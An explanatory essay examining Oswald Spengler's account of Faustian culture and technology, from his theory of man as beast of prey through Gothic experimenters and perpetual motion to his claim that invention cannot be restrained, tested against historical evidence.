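# Oswald Spengler on Faustian culture and the will to master nature through technology

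## Spengler, his book, and what he meant by "technics" and "Faustian"

Oswald Spengler (1880–1936) was a German philosopher of history, best known for *The Decline of the West*, published in two volumes in 1918 and 1922. It treats civilisations as living things that grow, age and die, and places modern Europe and America near the end of their life. Spengler had studied mathematics, philosophy and history, and was an unknown former schoolteacher when the first volume made him famous in defeated Germany. In 1931 he published a much shorter book, *Der Mensch und die Technik* (*Man and Technics*). In it he argues that Western machines come from a will to rule nature, and that neither usefulness nor profit explains them.

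The short book is a piece of a long one that Spengler never finished. According to *Spengler's "Der Mensch und die Technik"* (Farrenkopf, 1991), Spengler turned in the mid-1920s from the great civilisations to what came before them, partly because the ethnologist Leo Frobenius had criticised his treatment of early man. He planned a history of man from the beginning, but a mild cerebral haemorrhage in July 1927 set him back, and the size of the plan probably also kept him from finishing. On 13 March 1931 he received an invitation to join the managing committee of the Deutsches Museum in Munich, one of the world's leading museums of technology, and he promised a lecture for its annual meeting, "Kultur und Technik" ("Culture and Technology"). Many of the guests apparently expected a talk about the modern age, but Spengler sketched his new view of all human history. By July he had expanded the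 text into a book. The architect Fritz Schumacher (1931), lecturing that October, called the museum technology's Song of Songs and remarked that Spengler had chosen its yearly festival to argue that Nordic man would perish by his own technology.

Charles Francis Atkinson translated the book in 1932. Michael Putman revised that translation in 2015, restoring phrases that Atkinson had left out. Quotations from the book use Putman's wording, and those from *The Decline of the West* use Atkinson's. The preface to the 2015 edition, by Lars Holger Holm, is a partisan essay and not an authority on Spengler.

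### The two answers he rejected

In *Man and Technics*, Spengler (1931) argued that people began to ask what technology means, as opposed to how it works, only when factories, railways and steamships had grown too large to overlook. He found two existing answers and thought both were obsolete.

One view came from the heirs of German classicism, such as the scholar and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt. They measured an age by its paintings and books, and a ruler by his patronage of the arts. They considered business prosaic and engineering beneath culture. Spengler complains that these people used the economy every day but refused to think about it. He mocks the critic who thinks writing a novel matters more than building an aircraft engine.

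Spengler traces the other answer from the English utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Herbert Spencer, to the socialists of his own day. On this view, culture is whatever is useful to humanity, the useful is what makes most people happy, and happiness amounts to leisure. Machines exist to take over the work. Spengler replies that the workless paradise promised in novels like Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* would bore its inhabitants into murder and suicide, and that a permanent paradise contradicts the idea of progress. He also denies that technology saves labour, arguing that every discovery requires further discoveries, every satisfied wish creates a thousand more, and the number of workers needed rises.

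The point about labour is the strongest, though it is less effective against Mill than Spengler supposed, since Mill himself doubted in 1848 whether machines had yet lightened anyone's daily toil. It is also incomplete, because people may have built machines in the hope of saving labour even if the machines failed to do so.

### Technics as "the tactics of living"

The German word *Technik* means both technology and technique, and Spengler uses it in its broadest sense, which covers much more than machines. Spengler (1922) opens *The Decline of the West, Volume II* by contrasting plants with animals. An oak belongs to the landscape where chance rooted it, he says, while even the tiniest creature in a drop of water on one of its leaves can move and choose. In *Man and Technics* he adds that whatever moves freely has to hold its own against everything around it. Its life is a struggle, and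 technics is "the tactics of all life", the way a living being conducts that struggle.

Tools are therefore incidental to technics as Spengler defines it. What counts is "not the weapon, but the battle". A lion outwitting a gazelle has a technique without using any tool, and diplomats, riders and painters laying on colour have techniques too. Even with machines, Spengler puts the process first, holding that vehicles grew out of the ideas of driving, rowing, sailing and flying, and not out of the idea of a wagon or a boat. This is a sensible corrective to studying technology only through surviving tools. But the definition also favours his thesis. If technics means tactics in a fight, the claim that the will to win drives technology is already partly true by definition.

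Next he sorts the animals into two kinds. The plant-eater lives defensively, by ear and above all by scent, which warns it where danger lies so that it can run the other way. The beast of prey lives by its eyes. They face forward and fix together on one point, and this gives the animal a target and, with the target, a world: depth, distance, objects in definite places, a horizon. Spengler reads command into this way of seeing, because the hunter surveys its surroundings as a field of attack. "The world is the prey", he writes, and he derives human culture from that fact. Man in his view is a beast of prey, solitary, brave, crafty and cruel, with a will to be master for as long as he has existed. (Monkeys also have forward-facing eyes, and most of them live chiefly on fruit and leaves. Spengler passes over them.)

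In Spengler's theory, man differs from the other hunters because his technique belongs to the individual rather than the species, and the rest of the theory depends on this difference. Bees build their combs as they always have, whereas people consciously invent, learn, alter and improve their techniques. Spengler claims that only in humans has the individual broken free of the species. Field studies of chimpanzees since the 1960s have made the distinction less sharp, because they found tool habits that the young learn from their elders and that vary from group to group, but a large difference of degree remains.

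In Spengler's account, the hand made the break possible. The eye gives man command of the world in theory, and the hand gives him command of it in practice. Spengler insists that hand and tool appeared together, since an unarmed hand is useless as a weapon. Other predators are born with their weapons, but man chooses his, makes it to his own idea, and then uses it. Making and using therefore become separate skills, like building a violin and playing one. Spengler also traces two habits of mind to the eye and the hand. Priests and scholars use the first, looking for cause and effect and asking what is true, while generals, statesmen and merchants use the second, looking for means to an end and asking what works.

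Spengler's best example is fire. Many animals see how a fire starts, but only man thinks back from the end to the means and works out a procedure for starting one. He calls this the deed of Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods.

From that moment, in Spengler's telling, man is a rebel against nature. His weapons are artificial, unlike the lion's claws, and each new invention takes him further from nature and makes him more its enemy. Nature is stronger, and man remains part of it and dependent on it whatever he builds. "The fight against Nature is hopeless", Spengler writes, and yet man will fight it to the end. As proof, he cites the dead civilisations, which he counts as defeats. This proof is weak, because *The Decline of the West* says those civilisations died of old age, each having used up its own possibilities, which is different from being defeated by nature.

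The second and final upheaval in Spengler's account came sometime in the fifth millennium BC, when people began to act together by plan. This required sentences, and he thought speech began with orders and replies ("Do this!", "Ready?"), not with poetry or reflection. Planned work made possible flint mines with shafts and ventilation, seagoing ships and hundred-ton capstones. It also divided those who direct from those who carry out, and people who had been free predators became confined to tribe, state and house, which he saw as nature's revenge.

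### What later science has refuted

Much of this prehistory is wrong, as Farrenkopf acknowledges, although he thinks well of the book. Spengler believed that man appeared recently and all at once, through a sudden mutation, with hand, upright gait and posture complete. Farrenkopf counters with Lucy, a skeleton found in Ethiopia in the 1970s, which belonged to an early relative of man that already walked upright but had a brain of roughly ape size. He dates the first species of our genus to about two million years ago and the oldest stone tools then known to 2.6 million, and finds in Kenya have since moved the date for tools back to about 3.3 million. Spengler placed the origin of speech in the fifth millennium BC, but Farrenkopf reports that specialists place it at least 100,000 years ago. Writing came much later, around 3100 BC in Mesopotamia. Archaeologists who compare early people with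 living hunter-gatherers also contradict Spengler's picture of the lone hunter, concluding that early people could not have survived without a social life.

Spengler was largely right that the change to farming and village life was momentous and that history moved faster after it, though Farrenkopf dates the start of that acceleration to about 8000 BC.

This mainly undermines the view of man as a beast of prey. If people lived in groups and talked to one another for a hundred thousand years before farming began, then the solitary, commanding hunter does not represent original human nature, and Spengler cannot derive the drive to master the world from that figure. Spengler's separate claim about the West rests on a comparison of civilisations that he had worked out years earlier, when he was still calling "mankind" a zoological term or an empty word.

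### High cultures and the Faustian soul

*Longing, Dread and Care* (Swer, 2019) lists the eight high cultures that Spengler compares: Egyptian, Babylonian, Indian, Chinese, Classical (Greek and Roman), Arabian, Mexican and Western, with the Russian as a possible ninth. In his account, each arises independently, lives for about a thousand years, and goes through the same stages of life as an organism. He calls the last stage "civilisation", when the great cities have drained the countryside and the culture's forms have gone rigid. Each culture also has a basic image of space, its "prime symbol", which shapes everything from its temples to its mathematics. Spengler holds that members of one culture cannot really understand another.

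Three of these images matter most for technology. In *The Decline of the West, Volume 1*, Spengler (1926) calls the Classical world Apollinian, after Nietzsche, and says it saw the single, nearby, sharply bounded body as what is real. Home, in this view, was what a man could see from the citadel of his town. The Arabian or Magian culture, in which Spengler includes early Christianity and Judaism as well as Islam, saw the world as a cavern, closed overhead like the dome of Hagia Sophia in Constantinople. For the Western soul, he says, the symbol is "pure and limitless space." He calls this soul Faustian and dates its birth to the tenth century, on the northern plain between the Elbe and the Tagus. He classes the nude statue as Apollinian and the fugue as Faustian, and he contrasts the Greek temple, which rests on its ground, with the Gothic cathedral, which pulls upward and into the distance.

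Mathematics is Spengler's favourite example and the one he argues most closely. Greek geometers studied figures they could draw and measure, and their great unsolved problem was to turn a circle into a square of the same area. Western mathematics from Descartes onward deals in functions, which are rules that tie a change in one quantity to a definite change in another. Spengler compares two equations. In 3ˣ + 4ˣ = 5ˣ, the unknown is a definite number, 2, as the right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 illustrates. In xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, the letters stand for endless possible values, and the equation describes a relation among them. It is the equation in Fermat's theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers fit when n is above 2. Spengler says a Greek could not have seen the point of an equation that nobody meant to solve.

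This is hard to dismiss as a description of what each tradition emphasized, but the boundaries between the traditions are less clear. Pierre de Fermat wrote his theorem, which Spengler treats as an example of un-Greek thinking, in the margin of a Greek algebra text by Diophantus of Alexandria, next to a problem about splitting one square number into two. Spengler can reply that Diophantus was an early voice of the Arabian culture. He also grants that Archimedes came close to the integral calculus, but holds that the spirit of the work was still Classical. Because Spengler can reclassify exceptions in this way, his theory is hard to refute.

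Spengler links the Faustian idea of space to machinery through the will. He describes Faustian space as a reaching out into the distance that overcomes whatever is near and plain to the senses, not as an empty container, and he sees no basic difference between depth in space and will. He therefore also calls the West a "Will-Culture", and he explains its physics in the same way, with force and field replacing the Greek pair of matter and form. On this view, people who feel the world as force and distance will want to put those forces to work, and to keep doing so without limit. In *Man and Technics* this becomes "a will to power which laughs at all bounds of time and space". Spengler claims that the cold and privation of the North bred this will, but he offers no evidence.

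### Why Faust

The name "Faustian" comes from Goethe's play *Faust*, published in two parts in 1808 and 1832. Faust is a scholar who has studied everything and is satisfied by none of it. He makes a wager with the devil, Mephistopheles, who may have him if he ever begs a passing moment to stay. Part I shows him in his study at midnight and then in a love affair that destroys a young woman. Near the end of Part II he is old and powerful, and the sight of waves beating uselessly on a shore angers him. He wins a strip of coast from the emperor and drives back the sea with dikes and canals. When an old couple refuse to give up their cottage, Mephistopheles and his men burn it, and the couple die. Faust, now blind, hears spades and believes his workmen are digging a drain, but they are digging his grave. He dies picturing millions of free people on the new land, and angels carry off his soul,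 because a man who never stops striving can be saved.

Goethe's Faust closely fits Spengler's idea of the Western soul in his restlessness, solitude, distance and war on the sea, and even in the deaths of the old couple. Spengler treats the two parts of the play as two ages of Western culture. The "passionate student of solitary midnights" represents the culture in its inward youth. The Faust of Part II, who is practical, far-seeing and busy with the outer world, represents the same soul in old age, when the culture has become a civilisation. Spengler writes that Goethe foresaw the whole future of Western Europe in this older Faust. Spengler's own version of the story is a tragedy, with no angels to rescue Faust. But when he scolds the humanists for despising technology, he exempts Goethe, who had tried in Part II to fully understand the new world of facts.

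## How Spengler traced the machine to the faith and ambition of Gothic monks

Spengler saw the learned monk of the Gothic age as the historical counterpart of Goethe's student alone at midnight. The Gothic age was his name for the first centuries of Western culture, from about 1000 to the Reformation. The last chapter of *Man and Technics* and the chapter "The Machine", at the end of the second volume of *The Decline of the West*, describe how such monks prayed and fasted to learn God's secrets and came to want a machine that could run without God. Spengler finds two roots for this ambition, a moral one among warriors and a religious one.

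### Vikings of the blood and Vikings of the mind

Spengler starts with the voyages of the Norsemen, who reached Iceland in 861, the Caspian in 880 and North America about 1000. Their descendants, the Normans, conquered England in 1066. He calls these peoples "Vikings of the blood". He gives the name "Vikings of the mind" to the northern monks of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, who he says forced their way into the problems of physics with the same boldness and appetite for plunder, which in their case was knowledge.

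The comparison rests on Spengler's distinction between people who ask what is true and people who ask what works. In every high culture, he says, they form the two leading classes, the priests and the nobles respectively. Spengler thought the two were most irreconcilable in the West, and he traced their conflict from the medieval emperors and popes to the kings and revolutionaries of modern Europe. A learned monk belongs with the priests by profession, but Spengler describes him as pursuing truth with a noble's hunger, the way a raider pursues silver.

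The historical case for this link is thin. Spengler names no family, school or text that connects the longships with the lecture rooms of several centuries later, and the most famous victims of an early Viking raid were monks, at Lindisfarne in 793. Where geography does not fit his argument, he appeals to ancestry. He writes, without elaborating, that the Spaniards and Portuguese who sailed to America "must surely have been" mostly descendants of Germanic invaders.

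The first volume of *The Decline of the West* makes a better argument, based on morality. A Western moralist says "thou shalt" and means everybody. Epicurus gave advice and Buddha offered a pattern, but in Spengler's view neither felt any need to transform the people who ignored him. Luther, the Jesuits and the socialists did, and so did Nietzsche, despite his contempt for the morality of the herd. Spengler thinks the West gave Christianity this character, rather than the reverse, by turning a way to salvation that Jesus had recommended into a law that binds everyone. He finds in all this morality a "will to affect the distant", which is easy to connect with machines, since people who insist on changing how strangers behave are likely to want to change nature too.

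But Spengler's second volume contradicts his first. It describes how the Greek Pythagoreans of southern Italy forced their truths on their neighbours by political and military means and destroyed the city of Sybaris. It also describes how the armies of the early caliphs subdued souls as well as states. Spengler explains both as "Puritanism", a phase every culture passes through. If so, the wish to impose a creed on others does not set the West apart.

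### From worship to the working hypothesis

Spengler describes the religious part of this history as a series of small changes that the monks hardly noticed. They set out to know God, but increasingly sought him as an infinite, almost impersonal force present in everything rather than as a Lord on a throne. Studying light or magnetism therefore meant studying God at work, and research became a form of worship. Spengler quotes an old German mystic: "In thy serving of God, God serves thee." Anyone who learns how a force behaves can also use it, so the monks' theories became working hypotheses, which Spengler writes need only be practical, not correct.

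He explains the idea in the second volume of *The Decline of the West* with the image of a switchboard, where a workman presses a labelled button and produces enormous effects without knowing what they are. For Spengler, scientific theory is the set of labels. This position is close to what philosophers of science call instrumentalism, and it lets him hold that Western physics is the myth of one culture while admitting that the technology works.

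Spengler is less clear about whether religion gave rise to technology or the reverse. In the first volume, he writes that every natural science grows out of an earlier religion. In the second, the passion for technique comes first and leads the monks, without their noticing, to imagine God as the great master of the machine. If the second account is right, the monks' faith came from the technical drive rather than producing it. Spengler could answer that one soul expressed itself in both, but then religion would still not be the source of the machine. He also cites no theologian for the idea of God as an almost impersonal force, only the one anonymous mystic.

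Some of Spengler's scientific examples support his argument better than others. *Man and Technics* claims that Gothic thinkers never speculated merely to have a theory, and cites Robert Grosseteste, bishop of Lincoln from 1235, for his theory of space as a function of light. Grosseteste's short treatise on light describes how a first point of light spread out into a sphere and gave matter its dimensions. This was pure speculation, and it could not have given anyone control over nature.

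Spengler is less accurate about Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century Paris scholar who became bishop of Lisieux. He wrongly says that Oresme set out the Earth's motion round the sun more clearly and profoundly than Copernicus. In his French commentary on Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, finished in 1377, Oresme asked whether the Earth might turn on its axis once a day while the sky stood still, not whether it circled the sun. He argued that no observation could decide the matter, since an arrow shot straight up would share the Earth's motion and come down where it started. He then concluded that the sky turns and the Earth rests, as the Psalms teach. Spengler probably got the claim, directly or indirectly, from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who in 1909 had presented Oresme as a forerunner of Copernicus.

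Oresme's purpose also fits poorly with Spengler's account. Oresme recommended the exercise as a lesson for people who attack the faith by argument, because it showed how little argument can settle even about nature. He did consider a theory without believing it, but he was not seeking power through it.

Spengler is nearer the truth about Oresme's geometry. Oresme drew time as a horizontal line and speed as a height above it. If a body gains speed evenly from rest to a speed v in a time t, the figure is a triangle, and its area, ½vt, is the distance covered. The body would cover the same distance by moving at half its final speed throughout. Galileo later applied a similar figure to falling bodies, which Oresme had not done.

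### Experiment and the rack

In Spengler's account, experiment turns curiosity about nature into coercion. He calls it the "interrogation of Nature under torture with the rack, lever, and screw", and associates the phrase with Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century English Franciscan who promoted what Bacon called *scientia experimentalis*, or experimental science. In support, Spengler quotes Bacon's contemporary, the German Dominican Albertus Magnus: *experimentum enim solum certificat*, "for experiment alone gives certainty".

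Albertus wrote these words about herbs, in the sixth book of his treatise on plants. He explains there that he has tested some of what follows himself and has taken the rest from people who do not lightly report anything untested. Spengler also cuts the sentence short. Albertus wrote that experience alone gives certainty *in talibus*, "in such matters", because no one can deduce the properties of a particular plant by logic.

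Bénatouïl and Draelants (2011), in their *Introduction* to a volume on experience in medieval natural philosophy, warn against interpreting such passages as accounts of modern laboratory work. Medieval scholars often cited experiences they had only read about, and some counted spiritual experience too. Even when they looked for themselves, they generally observed nature without manipulating it to test a hypothesis. Bacon gave his experimental science great privileges over the other sciences, but Bénatouïl and Draelants say that he neither defined nor practised the experimental method. Krause (2024), in *Source Mining*, similarly argues that Albertus's appeals to experience concerned the hearer of a science more than the object it studied.

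Some medieval scholars did experiment. William A. Wallace, in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Saint Albertus Magnus* (2008), reports that Albertus opened eggs at intervals to follow the growth of the embryo. Albertus also showed that ants lose their sense of direction when their antennae are removed, and concluded that the antennae carry eyes. Pierre de Maricourt, known as Petrus Peregrinus ("the pilgrim"), is a better example. In *The Letter of Petrus Peregrinus on the Magnet, A.D. 1269* (1904), he describes cutting a lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock, in two and floating the pieces on water. Each piece had its own north and south poles. He also refuted the theory that compass needles point to iron mines in the far north. Lodestone occurs in many countries, he reasoned, so needles would point different ways in different places, and they do not. This is experiment in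 nearly the modern sense and the best medieval support that Spengler has, though floating a stone in a dish does not much resemble the torture to which he likened experiment.

Leibniz, rather than either Bacon, wrote of putting nature on the rack, in 1696, and he named Francis Bacon as a pioneer of the art. The image is often credited to Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher, who wrote in 1620 that nature betrays its secrets more readily under the "vexations" of art than when left to itself. Historians still dispute how much violence he meant by the word. Spengler's note to his own phrase refers only to his earlier book, but his levers and screws almost certainly come from Goethe's *Faust*, though he leaves out the warning that accompanies them there. In the first part of the play, Faust looks round at the instruments in his study and says that nobody can force from nature,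 with levers and screws, what she will not reveal to the mind.

### Greek statics, Arabian alchemy, Western dynamics

Spengler thought that other cultures had sciences of their own, which asked different questions. The Greek, he says, asked what a visible thing essentially is, and answered in terms of matter and form. His physics was a statics, an account of bodies and their states. The Arabian scholar practised alchemy. He looked for a secret substance behind the visible thing, such as the "philosophical mercury" that was thought to underlie all metals and to be able to change one into another, and Spengler says he hoped to gain nature's treasures by it without effort. Western investigators ask how they can master the invisible forces that make things happen, and their science is dynamics. The atoms of Democritus are tiny bodies with shapes and sizes, which knock against one another by chance,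 while Spengler describes the atoms of modern physics as centres of force that dominate the space around them.

This scheme fits Newton and Leibniz fairly well, but it fits the men with whom Spengler begins badly, because their work often belongs in the categories he assigns to other cultures. According to Wallace, Albertus seems to have experimented with alchemy, and tradition credits him with being the first to isolate arsenic. His mechanics was basically Aristotle's. Spengler names him among those who advanced mathematical methods, but Albertus gave mathematics only a subsidiary part in the study of nature. A study of Bacon's inventions at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science finds that Arabic works influenced him strongly, among them Ibn al-Haytham's optics and a book of secrets that circulated in Latin as the *Secretum secretorum*. A stronger example for Spengler's case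 is Jean Buridan, the Paris philosopher who held that a thrown stone carries an impressed force, which is greater the more matter the stone contains and the faster it moves. *The Decline of the West* names Buridan only in passing, among other Paris scholars, and *Man and Technics* leaves him out of its list of pioneers.

### A wheel that was to turn for ever

Spengler argues that earlier peoples had robbed nature of her materials and put animals and slaves to work, but Faustian man wanted to enslave her forces as well. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, since Roman millers had already harnessed rivers and sailors everywhere had harnessed the wind. Spengler says that Bacon and Albertus were already thinking of the steam engine, the steamship and the flying machine.

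In *In the Cloud*, a modern excerpt from a letter he wrote about 1260, Bacon does predict great ships that one man can steer and that move faster than if they were full of rowers. He also predicts cars that no animal pulls and a flying device whose seated pilot turns a crank to beat a pair of wings. He doesn't mention steam or say what would drive the ships or cars, and the flying machine runs on muscle. He says people made these things in antiquity and still make them, so he does not present them as a new conquest. The exception is the flying machine, which he has never seen, though he knows a wise man who has worked it out. The letter gives better support to Spengler's account of its mood, since Bacon wants instruments for escaping from prison, dragging a thousand men against their will, and terrifying an army with mirrors.

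The perpetuum mobile matters most to Spengler, and Peregrinus designed one. His letter describes a silver wheel, pierced to make it lighter, with slanting iron teeth round its rim, no further apart than the thickness of a bean. An egg-shaped lodestone sits beside the teeth on a fixed silver arm. Its north pole attracts the nearest tooth. The wheel's momentum carries the tooth past that pole to the south pole, which pushes it away as the next tooth arrives. A small brass or silver ball drops from gap to gap and adds its weight to the motion.

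Museo Galileo's *Rota perpetui motus* describes Petrus Peregrinus's account as the first extended treatment of a perpetual motion machine by a Western author, but finds it unclear. *The Perpetuum Mobile invented by Petrus Peregrinus*, a modern reconstruction, traces the usual picture of the machine to a printed edition of 1558 and shows that the picture contradicts the text.

No version can work, and Peregrinus had found part of the reason. Earlier in the letter he reports that a lodestone easily reverses the polarity of a piece of iron. An iron tooth therefore takes on the polarity opposite to that of the pole beside it, so both poles attract it. The lodestone pulls back on the departing tooth as strongly as it drew the tooth in.

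Permanently magnetic teeth would fail too. The force of a fixed magnet on a tooth depends only on where the tooth is, so each position θ of the wheel has a definite energy U(θ), and the turning force is −dU/dθ. After one full turn, every tooth is back where it began, so the energy gained is U(0) − U(2π) = 0. Friction uses up whatever energy the wheel had at the start. The ball adds no energy, because the wheel has to lift it as far as it falls.

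Spengler calls perpetual motion an unattainable limit, but he is interested in why anyone would want it. An ordinary machine depends on a river, wind or coal, while a machine that ran for ever on its own force would depend on nothing outside it except its owner's hand. Its owner would possess "a small world of one's own creation moving like the great world", whereas Prometheus stole only fire. Spengler believes that all later machines are attempts to come as close as possible to this one.

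The medieval texts do contain small worlds. Peregrinus proposed mounting a round lodestone on pivots, lined up with the axis of the heavens, and expected it to turn with the sky. Bacon hoped for a model of the heavens that would move by itself through the daily motion, and thought a king's treasure would hardly compare with it. But both men expected the real heavens to drive their models. Their small worlds would have depended completely on God's large one, and Spengler's inventor wants to escape that dependence. Peregrinus also had an everyday use in mind, since the owner of such a globe would need no clock. He advised the builder of the wheel to hide the works from unskilled viewers, which suggests showmanship more than a wish to rival God.

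### The Devil's work

In the second volume of *The Decline of the West*, Spengler says the monks felt the danger of their ambition. He likens them to Jesus on the mountain, where the Devil offers him all the power of the earth, but says they gave in again and again. He argues that anyone who did not share this ambition saw the machine as an attempt to depose God. For this reason, he says, believers have always thought it was the Devil's invention, and a long line of scientists, beginning with Bacon, suffered as magicians and heretics.

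The suspicion was real enough that Bacon opened his list of marvels by insisting they involved no magic. The evidence for persecution over machines is weaker. The encyclopedia article *Bacon, Roger* suggests that the distrust he met among the Franciscans probably arose from a rule of 1260, which forbade publication outside the order without prior approval. A Franciscan chronicle from about a century later says that the order imprisoned him for "suspected novelties", but it does not mention machines, and many historians doubt the story. Giordano Bruno, whom Spengler places at the end of the line that begins with Bacon, was burned at the stake in 1600 for his theology and cosmology.

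Other cases point the opposite way. Legend did turn Albertus into a magician, but Pope Pius XI made him a saint on 16 December 1931, a few months after *Man and Technics* came out. By the seventeenth century John Wilkins, a clergyman who later became a bishop, could call a book *Mathematicall Magick*. *Roger Bacon as Magician* (Molland, 2016) takes such titles as a sign of what magic and science had in common, since both aimed partly at application.

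Bacon wrote at the command of Pope Clement IV. As Matus shows, he told Clement that the Church absolutely needed this knowledge against the fury of Antichrist, and his *Letter to Pope Clement IV* summarised a plan to reform the sciences and society together. This part of Spengler's case holds up best, because five centuries before the factories a friar wanted engines and burning mirrors for the power they would give, and he had religious reasons for wanting them. But Bacon had a practical use in mind, arming the Church, and Spengler had hoped to keep the will to power separate from usefulness.

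### From the monk to the religion of technology

Spengler says that as the towns grew, technology passed to the middle class and the educated lay inventor succeeded the monk as "the expert priest of the machine", but lay engineers were involved from the start and supplied the best experiments. In *The Decline of the West*, he counts Peregrinus among "those strange Dominicans" who dreamed of perpetual motion in their cells. Nothing in Peregrinus's letter suggests that he was a Dominican. He signed it in an army camp outside Lucera, in southern Italy, in August 1269. According to the IET's *Archives biographies*, he worked on perpetual motion in his spare time there, between fortifying the camp and building machines to hurl stones and fire into the town. Bacon and Albertus were friars, but they taught in universities and were not monks in remote cloisters.

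The monks had studied force to serve God, but in the last stage, which came with the rationalism of the eighteenth century, Spengler says belief in technology itself became almost a religion. He compares technology to the Trinity, since it is eternal like the Father, redeems mankind like the Son, and enlightens us like the Holy Ghost. He calls its worshipper the "progress-philistine", a type he traces from Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the French physician who described man as a machine, to Lenin.

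Spengler means this as mockery and gives no evidence for it, though some exists. In the nineteenth century the French philosopher Auguste Comte founded a Religion of Humanity with its own priests and calendar, and he named one of the months after Gutenberg in honour of modern industry. In 1920 Lenin defined communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. The Trinity only slightly exaggerates the views of men like these. It describes less accurately the far larger number of people who expected engineers to provide clean water or a shorter working day, since they could hope for both without worshipping anything.

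## The inventor who wants to be God and does not count the consequences

According to Spengler, inventors did not share the hope of technology's worshippers that it would deliver mankind. His inventor takes up a problem because it is hard, enjoys beating it, and does not care whether the result helps or harms anyone. Spengler compares the moment when a new machine first runs with Columbus's first sight of land, and with the afternoon in 1870 when the Prussian commander Helmuth von Moltke watched his guns close the ring round the French at Sedan. He says all these men feel what a beast of prey feels with its victim quivering in its claws.

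Some inventors have described something similar. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, told a US government hearing in 1954 that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. But Spengler goes too far in claiming that all great inventions come from this delight. Humphry Davy, for example, refused to patent the safety lamp he designed for coal miners in 1815 because he wanted it to save lives. Spengler also weakens his own case by listing wealth among the things the inventor enjoys. He means wealth as a trophy, but the desire for that trophy is hard to tell apart from the profit motive he had set out to reject.

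### Prometheus and the theft of a world

Prometheus stole only fire, but Spengler's Faustian inventor wants "the world itself, complete with its secret of force". Prometheus still lived in a world that the gods made and ran, while the inventor who dreams of perpetual motion wants to replace that world. Spengler describes this dream as "to be oneself God".

The Greeks called this kind of overstepping hubris. Aristotle used the word for insulting or injuring someone for the pleasure of feeling superior, and later critics applied it to tragic heroes who forget their place before the gods and are punished for it. Both senses suit Spengler's inventor. Spengler calls the Faustian deed a sacrilege greater than anything Aeschylus or Shakespeare imagined, and he means this partly as praise. He ranks living beings by their strength and daring, so for him the greatest offence against nature is also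 the greatest achievement.

It is less clear whom the sacrilege offends. Spengler borrows *Deus sive Natura*, "God or Nature", from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, but nature as Spengler describes it has no moral rules, and predators do no wrong by attacking. So when he calls invention sacrilege, he can mean that the inventor takes away nature's privilege of creating and will suffer for it, but not that the inventor should not have done so.

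Prometheus also does not fit Spengler's inventor well. In the Greek tragedy *Prometheus Bound* he pities human beings, gives them numbers, writing and medicine as well as fire, and knows beforehand that Zeus will punish him. The Greeks took his name to mean "forethought". Spengler's inventor pities nobody and looks no further than his own success. He is more like Prometheus's brother Epimetheus, "afterthought", who accepted Pandora as a gift from Zeus and understood his mistake later.

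### Why Spengler thought nobody could hold invention back

On this psychology Spengler rests an argument that nobody can restrain technology. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. The inventor wants victory over a problem, and the consequences play no part in his motive.
2. Nobody can know in advance what an invention will do.
3. No inventor has ever suppressed a discovery because of the harm it might cause.
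4. Therefore people cannot turn back by any "wise renunciation", and technology will run on to its end.

If nobody can foresee the harm, however, no inventor has ever had grounds for suppressing anything, and the fact that none did is no evidence of their character. Spengler can show that inventors ignore harm only if some of it is foreseeable.

His own examples supply it. In 1897 the German firm BASF began to sell synthetic indigo, a blue dye, and within two decades it had ruined most of the Indian trade in the natural product. BASF can hardly have been surprised. It was already a leading maker of synthetic alizarin, a red dye that had put French growers of the madder plant out of business in the 1870s. Artificial rubber is an odder choice. Spengler writes that its effects on whole countries are still to come, so he foresees them in the very passage where he denies that anyone can. (He foresaw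 wrongly, since trees still supply nearly half the world's rubber.)

Spengler's remaining example is electric power from distant rivers, which he says had made Europe's old coal districts less valuable. The engineer Oskar von Miller had demonstrated long-distance transmission in 1891, when he organised the supply of power from a river at Lauffen to Frankfurt, 175 kilometres away. He later promoted water power in Bavaria because it had little coal, so the coal districts' loss accompanied a gain he had planned for Bavaria. Miller also founded the museum that invited Spengler to lecture.

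Elsewhere in the book Spengler says only that no discoverer has *accurately* foreseen the practical effect of his work, a claim that is much harder to refute. The career of the American engineer Thomas Midgley offers evidence for both sides. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Lead was a known poison, and Midgley fell ill from it. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson publicly predicted slow poisoning on a large scale, but sales went ahead. In 1928 Midgley helped find a non-toxic refrigerant to replace gases that killed people when they leaked. Nobody realised until 1974 that chemicals of this family could destroy the ozone layer.

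Leonardo da Vinci is a counterexample to the claim that no inventor ever held back. He wrote in one of his notebooks that he would not publish his method of staying under water, because evil men would use it to break open ships from below and drown the crews. His scruples were inconsistent, since in another note he planned just such an attack on galleys and recommended secrecy as a way to have no rivals.

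The biologists of the 1970s are a clearer case. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that would resist antibiotics or spread cancer, and Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with rules for containing the organisms.

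Spengler could reply that restraint stopped nothing in either case. About 1620 the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel took a submarine with oarsmen under the Thames without Leonardo's help. The DNA research resumed, and Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980. Restraint requires everyone to agree, because a single person who doesn't can still make the discovery. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that uranium might make a bomb possible and asked his colleagues to keep their results secret, but a team in Paris published anyway.

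This is a serious argument, and much of history supports it, but it is no longer Spengler's. It explains the advance of technology by rivalry, which drives cautious people as hard as conquerors, rather than by a Faustian soul. Rivalry also does not make restraint impossible. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Spengler might object that industry merely exchanged one refrigerant for another. That is largely true, and it suggests that people give up a technology most readily when they have a replacement.

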